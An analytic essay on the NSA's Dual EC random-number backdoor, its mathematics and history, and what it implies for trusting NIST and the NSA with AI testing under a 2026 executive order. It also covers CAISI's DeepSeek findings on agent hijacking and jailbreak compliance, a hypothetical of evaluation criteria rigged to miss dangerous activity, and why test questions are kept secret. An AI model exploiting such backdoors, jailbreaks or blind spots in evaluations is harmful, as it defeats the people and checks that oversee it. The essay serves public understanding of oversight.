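# The Dual EC backdoor as an argument against trusting government and security agencies with AI standards

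## What was Dual EC, and what did it do to trust in NIST?

Dual EC (Dual_EC_DRBG) was a method of generating random numbers for encryption. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved it in 2006 and withdrew it in 2014. It came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government systems. Its design left room for a backdoor, a deliberate hidden weakness that lets anyone who knows a secret defeat a system's protection. In 2013, the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents indicating that the agency had built one in. Some commentators now cite the episode when NIST or the NSA issues guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) or tests AI models.

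NIST, a non-regulatory agency of the Commerce Department, sets cryptographic standards for the civilian side of the federal government. Companies and other countries also adopt these standards widely, and *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) calls NIST the de facto international source of them. The paper also describes NIST's partnership with the NSA as lopsided. In 1987 Congress made NIST responsible for civilian standards and told it to draw on the NSA for technical advice, but a 1989 agreement between the agencies gave the NSA more control than the law seems to have intended. NIST needed the advice because it had only four cryptographers on staff when it approved Dual EC.

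Encryption keys are made from random numbers so that outsiders can't guess them. A computer can gather a little true randomness from physical processes, but too slowly for all the keys it needs, so it uses a pseudorandom number generator to produce many more numbers from that small amount. The generator is a fixed procedure with a secret internal state, and anyone who learns the state can compute all its later output. Some of the output is public. For instance, when a browser opens a secure connection, the browser and the server each send a random value unencrypted, then use further random values to make secret keys. A secure generator's public values must reveal nothing about the secret ones.

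### How the backdoor works

An elliptic curve is a set of points whose coordinates satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, here with arithmetic modulo a large prime. Points can be added by a fixed rule, so a point P can also be multiplied by a whole number s, where sP means the sum of s copies of P. Computing sP is easy, but there is no publicly known feasible way to recover s from P and sP at the sizes cryptographers use.

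Dual EC has two fixed public points, P and Q, and a secret state s. In each round the generator replaces s with x(sP), the x-coordinate of the point sP. It then computes x(sQ) with the new s, drops the top 16 bits and outputs the rest, which is 30 bytes in the 256-bit version.

Now suppose that someone knows a number d for which P = dQ, and sees one block of output. Sixteen bits are missing, so there are 65,536 possible values for the full x-coordinate. Only about half of them belong to a point on the curve, which leaves some 32,000 candidates. One candidate is the true point R = sQ. Multiplying it by d gives

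dR = d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

and x(sP) is the generator's next state. The attacker does the same with every candidate, predicts what each resulting state would produce, and discards those that fail to match the bytes that come next. From then on the attacker can compute the generator's output, including the parts that become keys.

Only the person who chose the points is likely to know d. Whoever makes Q by multiplying P by a secret number can easily compute d from that number, while everyone else has to solve the infeasible problem. A well-known way to avoid suspicion was to derive Q from a published string with a one-way function, so that anyone could repeat the calculation and nobody would plausibly know d.

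Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, made the attack public in August 2007 in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They could not test it on the official points without the secret, so they picked their own number and built a new Q from it. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to determine the generator's state. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. They did not know how Q was chosen, so they could not tell whether the designer knew the secret.

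Later work showed that the attack also works against real products. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) summarises experiments that the three ran with seven colleagues, again after swapping in points whose secret they knew. From a single web connection, a 16-processor cluster recovered the state of one version of BSAFE, a software library from the company RSA Security, in under three seconds. Another version took about an hour in the worst case, and Microsoft's library a little over three hours. The attack also works on recorded traffic, so an eavesdropper could store connections and decrypt them years later.

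### From draft to product

According to Kostyuk and Landau, the NSA brought Dual EC to NIST after first taking it to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where high fees or restricted membership keep most academic cryptographers out. In 2003 the US delegation objected to an entire ISO draft on random numbers and offered a 153-page replacement that already included Dual EC and its P and Q. ISO published a standard containing Dual EC in 2005. Meanwhile, NIST was working from the ANSI text.

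Several people noticed problems with Dual EC before NIST approved it. In October 2004 John Kelsey, one of the standard's two NIST authors, asked where Q came from. Don Johnson of the security company Entrust, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that Q could be generated another way, but that the NSA had vetoed the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said ten years later that he had missed the significance of this reply. In January 2005 two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom filed a patent application that described both the backdoor and ways of avoiding it. The full text was public by July 2006, but they drew no attention to it. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen in Norway sent NIST a paper showing that the output was measurably biased, and two researchers in Eindhoven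 strengthened his result in May. NIST published the standard in June with Dual EC in it and did not correct the bias.

According to Kelsey, when asked about the points, the NSA said that it had generated them "in a secure, classified way" and that it wanted devices already using them to be able to pass federal validation.

Nobody had to choose Dual EC, which was by far the slowest of the standard's four generators, but the validation rules tied those who did to the NSA's points. An appendix explained how users could generate their own P and Q, but advised against it. For any application that needed certification under FIPS 140-2, the federal standard for cryptographic products, the text required "One of the following NIST approved curves with associated points". The testing instructions also covered only those points. A cautious vendor could therefore close the possible backdoor by generating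 new points, but would lose the certificate. Bernstein and colleagues found this rule in the ANSI draft of June 2004, and it stayed unchanged when the section on alternative points was added.

Dual EC also remained a standard after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. Schneier (2007), in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, told readers not to use the generator "under any circumstances". NIST replied to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, or ever would, and kept Dual EC on its list. The generator was available in dozens of commercial libraries, though most cryptographers assumed that nobody used it. It was the default in BSAFE, so developers who gave no thought to random numbers got it automatically. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make it the default. Neither party has confirmed the payment, according to ITPro's *Ex-NSA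 director*.

Newspapers published the Snowden material in September 2013. Within days, NIST (2013) reopened the standard for comment and advised against using Dual EC, and RSA warned BSAFE developers not to use it, though it was BSAFE's default, according to a postscript to *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013). In April 2014, NIST (2014) removed Dual EC from the draft revision, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence, and told users to move to one of the other three generators. NIST released the final text in June 2015 and announced it in *NIST revises key computer security publication on random number generation* (2015).

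In December 2015 Juniper, a US maker of networking equipment, announced a security breach in its NetScreen products, whose operating system used Dual EC, apparently at the Defense Department's request. Kostyuk and Landau cite a Bloomberg investigation that reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had altered the generator's parameters in 2012. Such an intruder needs no secret from the NSA, because anyone who replaces Q with a point of their own making knows the matching d and can exploit the design just as its author could have.

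### What is proved about the NSA's intentions

Nobody disputes that Dual EC's mathematics made a backdoor possible. The claim that the NSA intended one rests on documents and circumstantial evidence. Nobody outside the agency has ever produced d, the secret number that relates the standard's two official curve points and would let its holder predict the generator's output.

The leaked papers described a programme to put "vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards for commercial cryptography. The first article in the *New York Times* described a 2006 standard in which two Microsoft cryptographers had found a fatal weakness in 2007. The newspaper reported that classified memos it had seen appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness, and that the agency privately called its standards effort "a challenge in finesse". The article did not name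 Dual EC, but no other standard fits the description.

The circumstances also suggest that the backdoor was deliberate. The NSA blocked the safe method of generating Q. In 2008 one of its employees co-wrote a proposal for web connections to reveal longer random values, which had no convincing security rationale and would have reduced the computation needed for the attack by a factor of about 65,000. Under the 2006 text of the standard, programs could mix extra input into the state, which often happened to break the backdoor. A March 2007 revision made the backdoor work again by adding another state update to each call, officially to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler change would have given better protection without helping an attacker.

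In Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography 'back door', say scientists*, Richard George, an NSA cryptographer for 41 years, says that the agency never tried to put a backdoor in a NIST algorithm and that its system generated P and Q at random. But George was passing on what others had told him about the points, and random generation does not exclude a backdoor. If Johnson's email was right, Q came from a random private key, and there could be a backdoor if anybody kept that key. Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA research director, conceded less than some headlines suggested. In the letter that ITPro quotes, he called the agency's continued support for Dual EC after 2007 "regrettable" and said the Defense Department's cost of switching was an inadequate reason for it, but he did not say that the NSA had held the key.

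Even severe critics of NIST find it plausible that the agency did not know of a backdoor. Donna Dodson, its chief cybersecurity adviser, told Physics World in 2014 that NIST had not known of one before September 2013 and still did not know whether one existed. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* (2014) suggests that NIST added the extra input for consistency with the other generators, unaware that this disabled the backdoor, and that the NSA then persuaded it to make the change that restored it. Kelsey's working notes support this account. Beside the passage on Dual EC's security, he wrote that he was "really blowing smoke here" and asked for someone who understood the attacks.

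### The 2014 review and the reforms

NIST asked its main advisory committee to examine how it made cryptographic standards, and the committee appointed a panel of seven outside experts. The panel found that NIST answered its questions openly but had been less consistently open when developing standards. Edward Felten of Princeton wrote that NIST had "deferred extensively to the NSA" and should at least have demanded evidence that the points were random. Bart Preneel of KU Leuven thought NIST had lost its credibility and would need several years to regain it. Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, wanted all communication with the NSA about standards to be in writing and on the public record. Dodson accepted the main criticism. NIST had asked whether the algorithm had a backdoor and found no evidence of one, but it had never asked whether one was possible.

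According to Kostyuk and Landau, NIST had more than tripled its number of cryptographers by 2019. It also published rules in 2016 that let it accept proposals for a standard only in writing, so that there is a record of who suggested what, and that commit it to naming the NSA as the designer whenever the NSA supplies a design. Such disclosure would have mattered in 2006, when none of the published documents connected Dual EC with the NSA. The reforms did not separate the two agencies, and federal law still requires NIST to consult the NSA.

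### Why NIST kept its place

Kostyuk and Landau attribute the limited damage partly to goodwill. Between 1997 and 2001, NIST had run an open international competition for a new encryption standard, with published attacks on every serious candidate, and had chosen a design by two Belgians. Many computer scientists had also worked with NIST for years, which tempered their criticism. Steve Lipner, a computer security veteran who sat on the 2014 panel, saw Dual EC as something that happened to NIST rather than something it caused. The panel's criticism and NIST's quick response then gave cryptographers reason to work with NIST again.

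NIST also kept its role because there was no good alternative. It has money, staff and a legal mandate, and its approval creates a market, since federal agencies must often buy what it approves. European governments mostly treat cryptography as national security, which lies outside the European Union's powers, and the larger states resisted a strong common agency. Few outsiders would trust a Chinese or Russian standard. Companies can sometimes impose a technique, as Google did with one elliptic curve, but their rivals doubt they would judge a contest fairly.

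When NIST called for post-quantum algorithms, meant to withstand attack by future quantum computers, it received 82 submissions from 25 countries. This is good evidence that cryptographers still wanted to work through NIST, but less clear evidence that they trusted it, because people also take part for the reward. "If NIST chooses my algorithm", one of them told Kostyuk and Landau, it would be in use all over the world. Several of the experts they quote had advised NIST, and Landau had served on a federal board that reviewed NIST's security work. They also interviewed the critics, but their judgement that Daniel Bernstein is "largely an outlier" in his distrust comes from conversations, not a survey.

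Bernstein reportedly complains that NIST issues standards too fast for proper scrutiny and that nobody can rule out a private channel to the NSA. For a time, suspicion spread even to older elliptic curves that the NSA had generated for ANSI and NIST had recommended to federal agencies in 1997, though no one has found a weakness in them. The suspicion persists. In *NSA up to their old tricks*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Stephen Farrell (2025) was still amazed that so many academic cryptographers had accepted a NIST post-quantum competition so soon after Dual EC. Farrell, who says he lacks their skills, concluded that cryptographers deserve trust for their expertise but no special trust for their general wisdom.

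The NSA has fared worse than NIST. It later asked ISO to standardise two of its ciphers, Simon and Speck, but kept refusing to explain the security reasoning behind their design, and ISO rejected them.

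## Who cites Dual EC in the AI debate, and against which institutions?

Few people cite Dual EC explicitly when they argue about AI. The clear cases are a 2024 forum comment about NIST's AI testing centre and two articles of 7 December 2026 about the NSA's efforts to control AI research on codebreaking. Only the forum comment concerns AI safety standards. Other critics object to secrecy or political influence without mentioning Dual EC. NIST and the NSA do very different things in AI, so an argument against one may not apply to the other.

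### NIST's framework and testing centre

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary guidance on managing the risks of AI systems. NIST wrote it in the open. In 2021 it promised to publish every comment it received "as-is, with no edits or redactions", and in 2022 it asked for comments on a second draft. Biometric Update's *NIST listening to AI community on a proposed risk management framework* describes the framework as a voluntary and collaborative document.

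The testing centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". The centre tests models before their public release and relies on companies to agree to the tests. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every leading developer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

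In 2026 CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), cites two anonymous former officials who say the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

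CAISI has a budget of only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also has no permanent leader. One director lasted only days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. The reported pressure on CAISI comes from the White House, not an intelligence agency, so Dual EC is not an obvious precedent.

### The NSA and Executive Order 14409

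In 2023 the NSA announced an AI Security Center, since renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* gives the centre's purpose as promoting the secure development and use of AI in national security systems and among defence contractors. The centre looks for vulnerabilities in AI systems and develops and promotes its own security best practices. One critic of the centre in 2023 cited the NSA's data collection, not Dual EC.

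Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the NSA a much larger role. The text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), sets out a procedure for AI models that could be powerful tools for hackers:

1. Several departments create a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of a model's cyber abilities, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They had 60 days to do this. The NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA are among those responsible, while NIST has only a consulting role.
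2. The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model performed.
3. A developer may volunteer to take part. It can ask whether a model under development meets the definition, and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". It can also help choose those partners.

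Under the order, the 30 days end when the model goes to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* instead describes them as the period before publication. If the public gets the model later than the partners do, the government will have had it for longer than 30 days. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it hours before the planned signing and said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead.

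The order bars using this procedure to create a mandatory licence for new models. But Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, argued in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that only the access is voluntary: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He complained that companies can neither see nor contest the benchmark behind the label. This is an objection to secrecy, and the quoted post does not mention Dual EC.

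The NSA also has an interest in using the models it assesses. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

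The government has gone beyond voluntary review. By July, according to the Congressional Research Service, it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. In December, VandeHei (2026) made the broader claim in an Axios article, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the NSA's hidden role to "a secret regulatory regime". The article does not identify the models or the sources for this, or explain the legal basis, so the claim is hard to check.

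VandeHei approves of the arrangement, arguing that no other federal agency has the expertise and staff to test the best models for dangerous abilities. A similar imbalance in expertise helped Dual EC get into a NIST standard.

### The forum comment about rigged criteria

In April 2024 the Commerce Department appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, as head of AI safety at what is now CAISI. In an online discussion of the appointment, one commenter argued that many people had stopped trusting NIST because of Dual EC. The commenter then imagined a backdoor in safety evaluations: if the NSA were doing something very dangerous with AI, NIST could write its criteria so that the evaluations would not detect it.

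The commenter gave no evidence that anyone had done this or planned to. The commenter praised NIST's earlier work on computer security and saw nothing odd in its developing criteria for AI, but tentatively concluded that international groups should write such criteria because a country's spy agencies can subvert its standards body.

The comment also asserts that NIST deliberately put the backdoor into Dual EC. The evidence points to the NSA instead, and NIST's own authors seem not to have understood the danger. Even Daniel Bernstein, one of NIST's harshest critics, instead blamed it in comments on the cr.yp.to blog (2014) for standardising a generator that researchers had already shown to be flawed, and for not properly crediting the design to the NSA. These are serious failures of scrutiny and candour, but they are different from deliberately planting a backdoor.

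If NIST had planted the backdoor, there would be a strong case for keeping NIST away from AI standards altogether. If the NSA exploited NIST's trust and lack of expertise, the important questions are how much influence the NSA has over the criteria and whether NIST can check what it receives. The second account is enough to support the commenter's worry about spy agencies.

The proposal to have an international group set AI standards is weaker than it looks, because ISO, an international body, adopted Dual EC even before NIST did. Such a group would have to be able to examine and reject what a powerful member offers.

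The scenario is also out of date because it assumes that the NSA would need to work through NIST, as it did with Dual EC. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps build the cyber benchmark and its director decides which models cross the threshold. Anyone who suspects the agency of sparing its own activities could now criticize its direct role, though there is no public evidence that it has done so.

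### The dispute over AI cryptography research

The other two citations come from a dispute that became public in December 2026. AI models had become good enough at mathematics to threaten some of the encryption that protects the internet. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant problems. They had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

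The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reports that all three companies paused at the NSA's request. Anthropic had been holding back since October, and Google's research almost stopped in November.

On 2 December the NSA urged the owners of systems that hold classified information to move faster to post-quantum encryption. In a joint statement with CISA and the White House cyber office, it also disclosed that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but it did not identify the algorithms. Late the next day, NIST posted a short statement expressing confidence in its post-quantum standards. As Soghoian (2026) complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the NIST statement also named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private discoveries. On 5 December OpenAI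 and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some existing encryption. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the post-quantum standards.

Reuters then reported that the NSA was considering permanent controls. Under the proposals, people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, commercial users would face limits on using AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, and the NSA would see any significant findings first. The agency had shared the proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would become formal rules, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Clearances are common for private employees on sensitive government projects, but the government has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Such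 a rule would be the strictest US limit on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of many encryption programs.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role, calling codebreaking research a "huge national security issue". He thought the government was right to decide "who sees what when". OpenAI and Anthropic already limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses in widely used cryptography. However, Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that leading companies and independent experts believed research controls would damage national security.

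Of the three proposals, the first look is the most closely connected to Dual EC. The NSA breaks codes, so it could exploit a weakness that it learned of before anyone else. Dual EC's critics suspect that the NSA had such an advantage for years.

#### Hinchcliffe's essay

In *The New Crypto Wars* (2026), Dion Hinchcliffe, chief research officer at the research firm Frontier, cites Dual EC in a timeline of events leading up to the dispute. The essay argues for open foundations and accountable institutions and against "a permanent monopoly over discovery". It bases its case against the NSA on the agency's record, which Hinchcliffe believes makes demands for renewed secrecy "extraordinarily difficult to accept". That record includes Dual EC, leaked plans to influence commercial cryptography, and NSA malware that could hide in hard drive firmware.

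Hinchcliffe also warns readers not to strengthen a justified argument with accusations that the evidence does not yet support. He writes that the public record does not establish that the newly disclosed weaknesses are deliberate NSA backdoors.

Much of the speculation concerns P-256, a NIST-approved elliptic curve that much of the internet uses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the secret discovery might be an attack on 256-bit curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, the security writer who had warned against Dual EC in 2007, reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256 was "broken", though he added that cryptographers use that word differently from most people. The NSA supplied the seeds, or starting values, for NIST's curves, so a reader who knows about Dual EC might assume that the agency had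 planted the suspected weakness too.

Hinchcliffe points out that Dual EC was a random-number generator, so its backdoor does not show that P-256 is broken. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic reproduced NIST's curve seeds by running an ordinary pseudorandom generator started from timestamps, which makes it less likely that someone searched for seeds that would give weak curves. Hinchcliffe grudgingly includes this result, saying it also looks like "revisionist history". Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, accepts it more readily, but still states as fact that the NSA put a backdoor in Dual EC.

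The NIST curves show the limits of arguing from reputation. Dual EC gave cryptographers a good reason to investigate other material from the NSA, but when researchers found the probable origin of the curves' seeds, the explanation was fairly innocent. If P-256 turns out to be weak, that alone will not show that the NSA knew of the weakness when it supplied the seeds.

#### Castro's article

Daniel Castro, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, also blames the NSA for Dual EC. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) describes it as a case of the agency secretly influencing a NIST standard and says the affair damaged confidence in the government's involvement in cryptographic standards.

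Castro cites Dual EC alongside the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the Clinton administration proposed in 1993. Government agencies would have held copies of its keys so that they could decrypt communications when authorised. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability in the system, and the administration eventually abandoned the chip. Castro concludes that the United States should protect open research and responsible disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to those who can fix it before publishing the details.

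Dual EC supports this argument whatever the NSA intended. The NSA supplied the suspect points, and the Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson published the attack. If the researchers had needed clearances for such work, or had been required to show it to the NSA first, the agency could have learned of the attack before the public did and might have had a say in who heard about it.

However, the case for some delay is stronger in 2026 than it was in 2007. Users of Dual EC could switch to another generator in the same standard. Replacing elliptic-curve encryption across the internet is a much larger job, and anyone who published a practical attack before it was finished would help criminals and foreign governments. Dual EC is a reason not to let the NSA alone decide how long the delay lasts and who learns of the weakness, but it does not show that researchers should publish everything at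 once.

### Related criticism

Soghoian, writing about the same dispute, mentions that Snowden's leaks revealed the NSA "sneaking backdoors into hardware and standards", but he mainly asks whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses that the AI companies found, which only people with access to classified information can answer. If the NSA did know and kept quiet so that it could exploit them, he argues, the country could have avoided a rushed and expensive change of encryption. The government has a process for deciding whether to disclose flaws it discovers, but Soghoian considers it tilted towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. His complaint differs from the one over Dual EC, where the NSA is accused of creating a weakness rather than concealing one it had found.

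Most other recent mentions of Dual EC concern cryptography alone. Farrell, for instance, raised it against NIST's post-quantum competition. None of the three explicit citations in the AI debate is aimed at NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. In the public consultation on that framework, Englander and Wang (2021) instead wanted the agency to do more to seek out AI safety researchers.

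## Would openness and independent checks prevent a repeat in AI?

Outsiders need something to examine before they can find a flaw in a standard or clear it of suspicion, and someone has to act on what they find. Dual EC's design was public, but NIST approved it anyway. In AI, the NSA's cyber benchmark is classified, while CAISI has published detailed results for several models.

### The origin of NIST's curves

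In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, including P-256. Each has the form y² = x³ − 3x + b modulo a prime, and a badly chosen b could make it weak. The designers derived b from a published 20-byte seed with a one-way function, to show that they had not picked a convenient value. But anyone who knew of a rare weakness could have tried seed after seed until one produced a weak curve. The BADA55 Research Team, which criticised the method, pointed out that a curve would pass the check "even if seeds were generated with no randomness at all".

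The NSA supplied the seeds without explaining them, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Cook recounts that when Daniel Bernstein asked about them in 2014, Jerry Solinas of the NSA replied that he had made them from a humorous English sentence but had forgotten the wording. One recollection was that the sentence resembled "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas died in early 2023. Later that year, Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who could explain the seeds, or triple that if the winner gave it to a non-profit.

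Anthropic's researchers claimed the prize in October 2026. The seeds came from clock readings fed into a standard random-number routine called drand48, not from a sentence. The routine produces one byte at a time, every 20 bytes make a candidate seed, and the program rejects candidates that do not give a valid curve. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes writing his own version of the program to verify the claim, so readers do not have to rely on Anthropic's word. For P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed is the 1,842nd candidate.

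Nobody knows why the NSA skipped the 876th candidate from the same clock reading, which also gives an acceptable curve. Across all the curves, there are about twice as many acceptable seeds as published ones. Valsorda suggests that a software bug may have been the cause, but found no explanation that fits well. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, adds that most of the base points, the fixed starting points for calculations on the curves, are still unexplained.

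These gaps leave little room for a backdoor. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so someone free to choose any second in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 acceptable candidates, would have had about a billion (2³⁰) options. Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to rig a curve that relied on 2⁷⁰ options, about a trillion times as many.

The suspicion therefore looks largely unfounded, and the NSA could have prevented it in 2000 by publishing a short program and a few clock readings. It is less clear how much harm the agency's silence did. Cook says that suspicion held back adoption of the curves. Valsorda says practitioners had no serious concerns, but he offered the bounty partly because he thought the speculation harmed confidence in sound cryptography. Robinson writes in *A Good Day for Cryptography* (2026) that such doubt "chips away at trust". Her organisation, the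 Internet Security Research Group, received the bounty.

A designer can also prevent such doubts. CryptoExperts' *Million Dollar Curve* proposed deriving a curve from national lottery draws in February 2016, which the designers could not have controlled.

### What critics want from AI testing

The seeds were public, so outsiders could test one theory after another until they found the answer. They can't do that with the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, lists what the arrangement lacks:

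- published criteria for the benchmark
- unclassified summaries for Congress
- a role for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress
- a way to obtain the criteria or results through freedom of information requests.

Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where some mix of published criteria, public comment and reviewable records lets outsiders check the government's decisions. She would have preferred an order that created a public evaluation standard, and she predicts that very few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them. She does not mention Dual EC, but ISO's rejection of the NSA's Simon and Speck ciphers is some evidence for her prediction.

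Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked for less in a letter to two White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He requested that CAISI be free to publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that publishing findings helps American researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Budd also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI. He does not mention Dual EC either, and nothing in the letter suggests distrust of the NSA.

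The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

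Such assessors would be independent of the AI companies, but less so of the government. The centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The NSA sponsors one of the four suggested centres, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. These assessors could catch an honest mistake, but they would be less convincing if people suspected the NSA itself, as they did over Dual EC. The Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, would be better placed to investigate such suspicions, though it would need technical experts with clearances.

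A second proposal aims to reduce the influence of AI companies, which now test their own models or choose who does. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a federal body that would accredit auditors, fund them through voluntary industry fees and assign them to audits, so developers could no longer pick lenient ones. According to the memo, recent Supreme Court decisions have constrained the independence of federal agencies, and a federal clearinghouse could face the same political pressure as CAISI. Both proposals are based on concerns about conflicts of interest, not on Dual EC.

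Accredited auditors also need enough access to the models to repeat the government's tests. When CAISI measured the abilities of three leading American models in 2026, it used versions with some safeguards switched off so that refusals would not lower their scores. The public cannot get those versions, and an outside auditor would need them to check CAISI's numbers.

### What publication revealed about the DeepSeek tests

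CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, gave outsiders plenty to argue with. The full report ran to 69 pages, according to Mireles (2025), in *U.S. NIST Report on DeepSeek*. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. There were 19 benchmarks, some public and some private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

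- The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best to perform at a similar level.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.
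- With a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
- DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited CAISI's report as proof that "American AI dominates". Eric Hartford, who makes AI models without the usual restrictions, called it a "political hit piece". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he makes several criticisms that readers can check against what CAISI published.

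Some of the criticisms are valid. Outsiders cannot reproduce results from private benchmarks. CAISI looked for Chinese government narratives but, Hartford says, did not test American models for American bias, so the result does not show which models are more politically biased overall. He also notes that DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China, while a downloaded copy of the model need not send data anywhere. A warning about the app therefore does not necessarily apply to the downloaded model.

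Other criticisms are weaker. Hartford says that CAISI did not compare DeepSeek with other open models, but it did compare it with gpt-oss, though not with Llama or Mistral. He treats the cost finding as a claim about the price per token, the unit of text that developers charge for, whereas CAISI compared the cost of reaching a similar level of performance. He is right that the report contains no evidence of a backdoor in DeepSeek's models, but CAISI's summary does not allege one.

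If the evaluation had been classified, the public might have heard only Lutnick's conclusion. Outsiders could not have pointed out that some benchmarks were private, or that the hijacked agents did their damage in a simulation. They also could not have known that the cheaper American model was GPT-5 mini (named in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, 2025) rather than the full-size GPT-5.

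Publication also let readers follow CAISI's findings over time. In May 2026 it reported that a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. This reversed the earlier finding on cost and did not suit Lutnick's message, which is modest evidence that CAISI was reporting what it found.

In June 2026, newspapers reported a halt to CAISI's publications, but it was only partial. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on another Chinese model, is dated 8 July. It gives scores for American models only for comparison. If CAISI publishes full reports only on Chinese models, people will learn much more about the weaknesses of those models than about the weaknesses of American ones.

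### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep some test material secret. If the questions are public, a developer may train a model on them, deliberately or by accident when collecting text from the internet. The model can then score well from memory without the ability the test is meant to measure.

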